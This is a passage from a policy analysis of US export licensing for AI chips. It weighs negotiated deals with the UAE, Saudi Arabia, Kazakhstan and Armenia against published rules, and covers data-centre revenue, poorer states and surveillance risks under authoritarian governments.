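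Kazakhstan could receive about $420 million a year from electricity and data-centre fees, equal to 14% of the $3 billion in export revenue and about 0.14% of the country's GDP. Electricity for 100,000 GPUs, at 2.25 kilowatts each and an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $100 million. Kazakhtelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, would receive the other $320 million if it charged $120 per kilowatt a month for buildings, cooling and connections. Taxes, wages and any share Kazakhtelecom has in the venture would add to Kazakhstan's total. Much of the remaining revenue would go to the American company that owns the computers, its lenders and the makers of the hardware.

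That is still a reasonable return on coal power that might otherwise have no buyer nearby. A small share of the cluster would also greatly increase Kazakhstan's own supply of computing power. One per cent of Firebird's licensed chips is 450 GPUs, or 27 million TPP if they are GB300s, compared with at most 16 million for the state supercomputer. A contract reserving that 1% for universities and start-ups, at a price they could afford, would do more for Kazakh research than the other 99%. Firebird's plans for a laboratory in Astana suggest it may offer something similar, but it has not published an amount.

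A country gains some benefits from hosting a data centre even if the centre has no local customers. The government can tax and regulate the site, and in an emergency it could try to take control of it. The country also gains engineers with experience of running large clusters. Uzbekistan gets none of these benefits when its companies rent computing capacity in Frankfurt, though it also avoids the cost of building power stations for servers owned by others.

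### The case for negotiated access

Supporters of negotiated access argue that it lets Washington reward governments and companies that have earned its trust. BIS used this reasoning for the UAE in the Federal Register, where it said the July rule gives secure access to "trusted entities" and recognises the country's commitment to effective export controls.

Their best evidence is G42. According to Carnegie, the company sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei technology and formed a partnership with Microsoft after months of negotiations over access to NVIDIA chips. G42 would have had much less reason to make these costly changes if it could have bought the chips freely.

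The G42 case is good evidence for requiring a licence, but it does not show that individual deals work better than published rules. The 2025 rule would have imposed similar conditions on every national operator. Carnegie reports that officials wrote that rule partly because the G42 negotiations had taken so long and frustrated most people involved. The officials doubted they could repeat the process for every country and company.

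Individual deals have an advantage over a general rule because officials can ask more of a risky buyer than of a safe one and can approve chips in instalments. Soliman also counts the November 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent for later agreements, part of what he calls "Compute Diplomacy". But a company in Tashkent or Muscat cannot do much with that precedent while the security conditions are secret.

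Supporters also point to investment. The UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large as its own, and Kazakh companies signed deals worth about $17 billion in Washington several months before Firebird's licence became public. But Gulf funds were already investing heavily in the United States, and Kazakhstan needed aircraft anyway. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the money depended on chips. There is considerably better evidence for security concessions than for extra investment.

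### Whether buyers can rely on it

A large data centre takes a year or more to plan and build, and American policy has recently changed faster. A Malaysian company that started planning in late 2024, when it could buy chips freely, has since faced the threat of a national ceiling on chips and, from November 2026, a licence requirement.

The Stanford memo reports that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that unpredictable policy may counteract the natural appeal of American technology. The US government increased these fears in 2026 by blocking access to Fable, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. According to the memo, people abroad worried less about the model's dangers than about an American "kill switch". A country with its own GPUs would still depend on Washington to run an American company's unpublished model on them.

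Defenders of individual deals can fairly reply that the general rule was no more dependable. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, while the Emirati and Saudi partnerships of 2025 have lasted and led to approvals. A president may be more reluctant to break an agreement he announced himself than to repeal his predecessor's regulation.

The same reply suggests a weakness in these agreements, since a new president might value them as little as President Trump valued the AI Diffusion Rule. Regulations must at least be public, and companies can comment on them and sometimes challenge them in court. A Saudi company that loses its place in a diplomatic queue has no similar recourse.

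### Poorer states

Arafeh (2025), in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Gulf's lead in AI could widen inequality across the Middle East and North Africa. Investors would put more money into countries that already have data centres, and skilled workers and start-ups would follow. If automation also reduced the Gulf's demand for migrant workers, countries such as Egypt and Jordan would receive less money from their citizens abroad. These countries already receive aid from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and might come to depend on them for AI services and cybersecurity too.

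Negotiated licensing could make this worse, because poorer governments have less to trade. The Stanford memo suggests that a bargain over advanced AI is most workable with countries that have something the US wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It is unclear what leverage other countries have.

But licensing is seldom the obstacle to building a large cluster in these countries. Arafeh herself points to debt, inflation, unreliable electricity and political instability. Jordan and Egypt, like Saudi Arabia, have had a presumption of approval since 2023. A bigger quota would not have helped Kyrgyzstan, because buying its full national allocation would have cost nearly a tenth of its GDP.

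Armenia is a partial counterexample. It has about three million people and little spare capital, yet *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Firebird has received licences for tens of thousands of GPUs there, including 41,000 GB300s in a second approval. Kemelova reports that Firebird plans to have more than 70,000 GPUs in Armenia by the end of 2027. A poor country can therefore do well from negotiation if an American company brings the money and Washington has a diplomatic reason to agree. In Armenia's case, that reason was a peace agreement with Azerbaijan, which Tajikistan or Jordan could hardly copy.

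For most poorer countries, an exemption for small orders would be more useful than a place in these negotiations. A university in Amman or Dushanbe could buy one server without having to find a supplier willing to apply for a licence. BIS could set the limit far below the 2025 level of 1,700 H100s, at perhaps 50 or 100, and keep almost all of its leverage over large projects. Smuggling would remain a risk, but each front company could obtain far fewer chips.

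### Powerful computing under authoritarian governments

Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan as "not free". Arafeh expects Emirati and Saudi dominance in AI to bring more advanced surveillance, intelligence and military capabilities. The UAE's armed forces can already import any number of GPUs without a licence. The 2025 rule would have prohibited approved operators from supporting unlawful surveillance, but the UAE's list has no such condition.

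Limits on large clusters would do little to prevent surveillance, however, because it needs relatively few chips. Suppose one H100 can transcribe speech 200 times faster than people talk. About 350 of them, roughly a fifth of the annual limit in the small-purchase exception, could then transcribe ten minutes of phone calls a day from each of ten million people. A government that wanted such a system could also use older or Chinese hardware.

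Large clusters matter more for training advanced models, including ones that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. If Humain put its 35,000 GB300s in one cluster and ran them at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Under the 2025 rule, even an approved operator would have needed BIS's permission to train an unpublished model with more operations than that in Saudi Arabia. BIS may have put a similar condition in Humain's licence, but the public cannot check.

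Supporters reply that American companies will run many of the largest sites, and that Gulf states would turn to China if the US refused to sell them chips. American operators reduce the risk in normal times, though they could not stop a host government from seizing a site. The argument about China was weak in January 2025, when Carnegie found no sign that Huawei had equipped data centres abroad with its own advanced chips. It will become stronger if Chinese factories produce more chips than their home market needs.

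Washington also keeps some influence after delivery, because a buyer that wants to stay competitive needs new GPUs every few years. This influence is stronger over a company like Humain, which has foreign customers to keep, than over a ministry or an army that can use the same chips for a decade.
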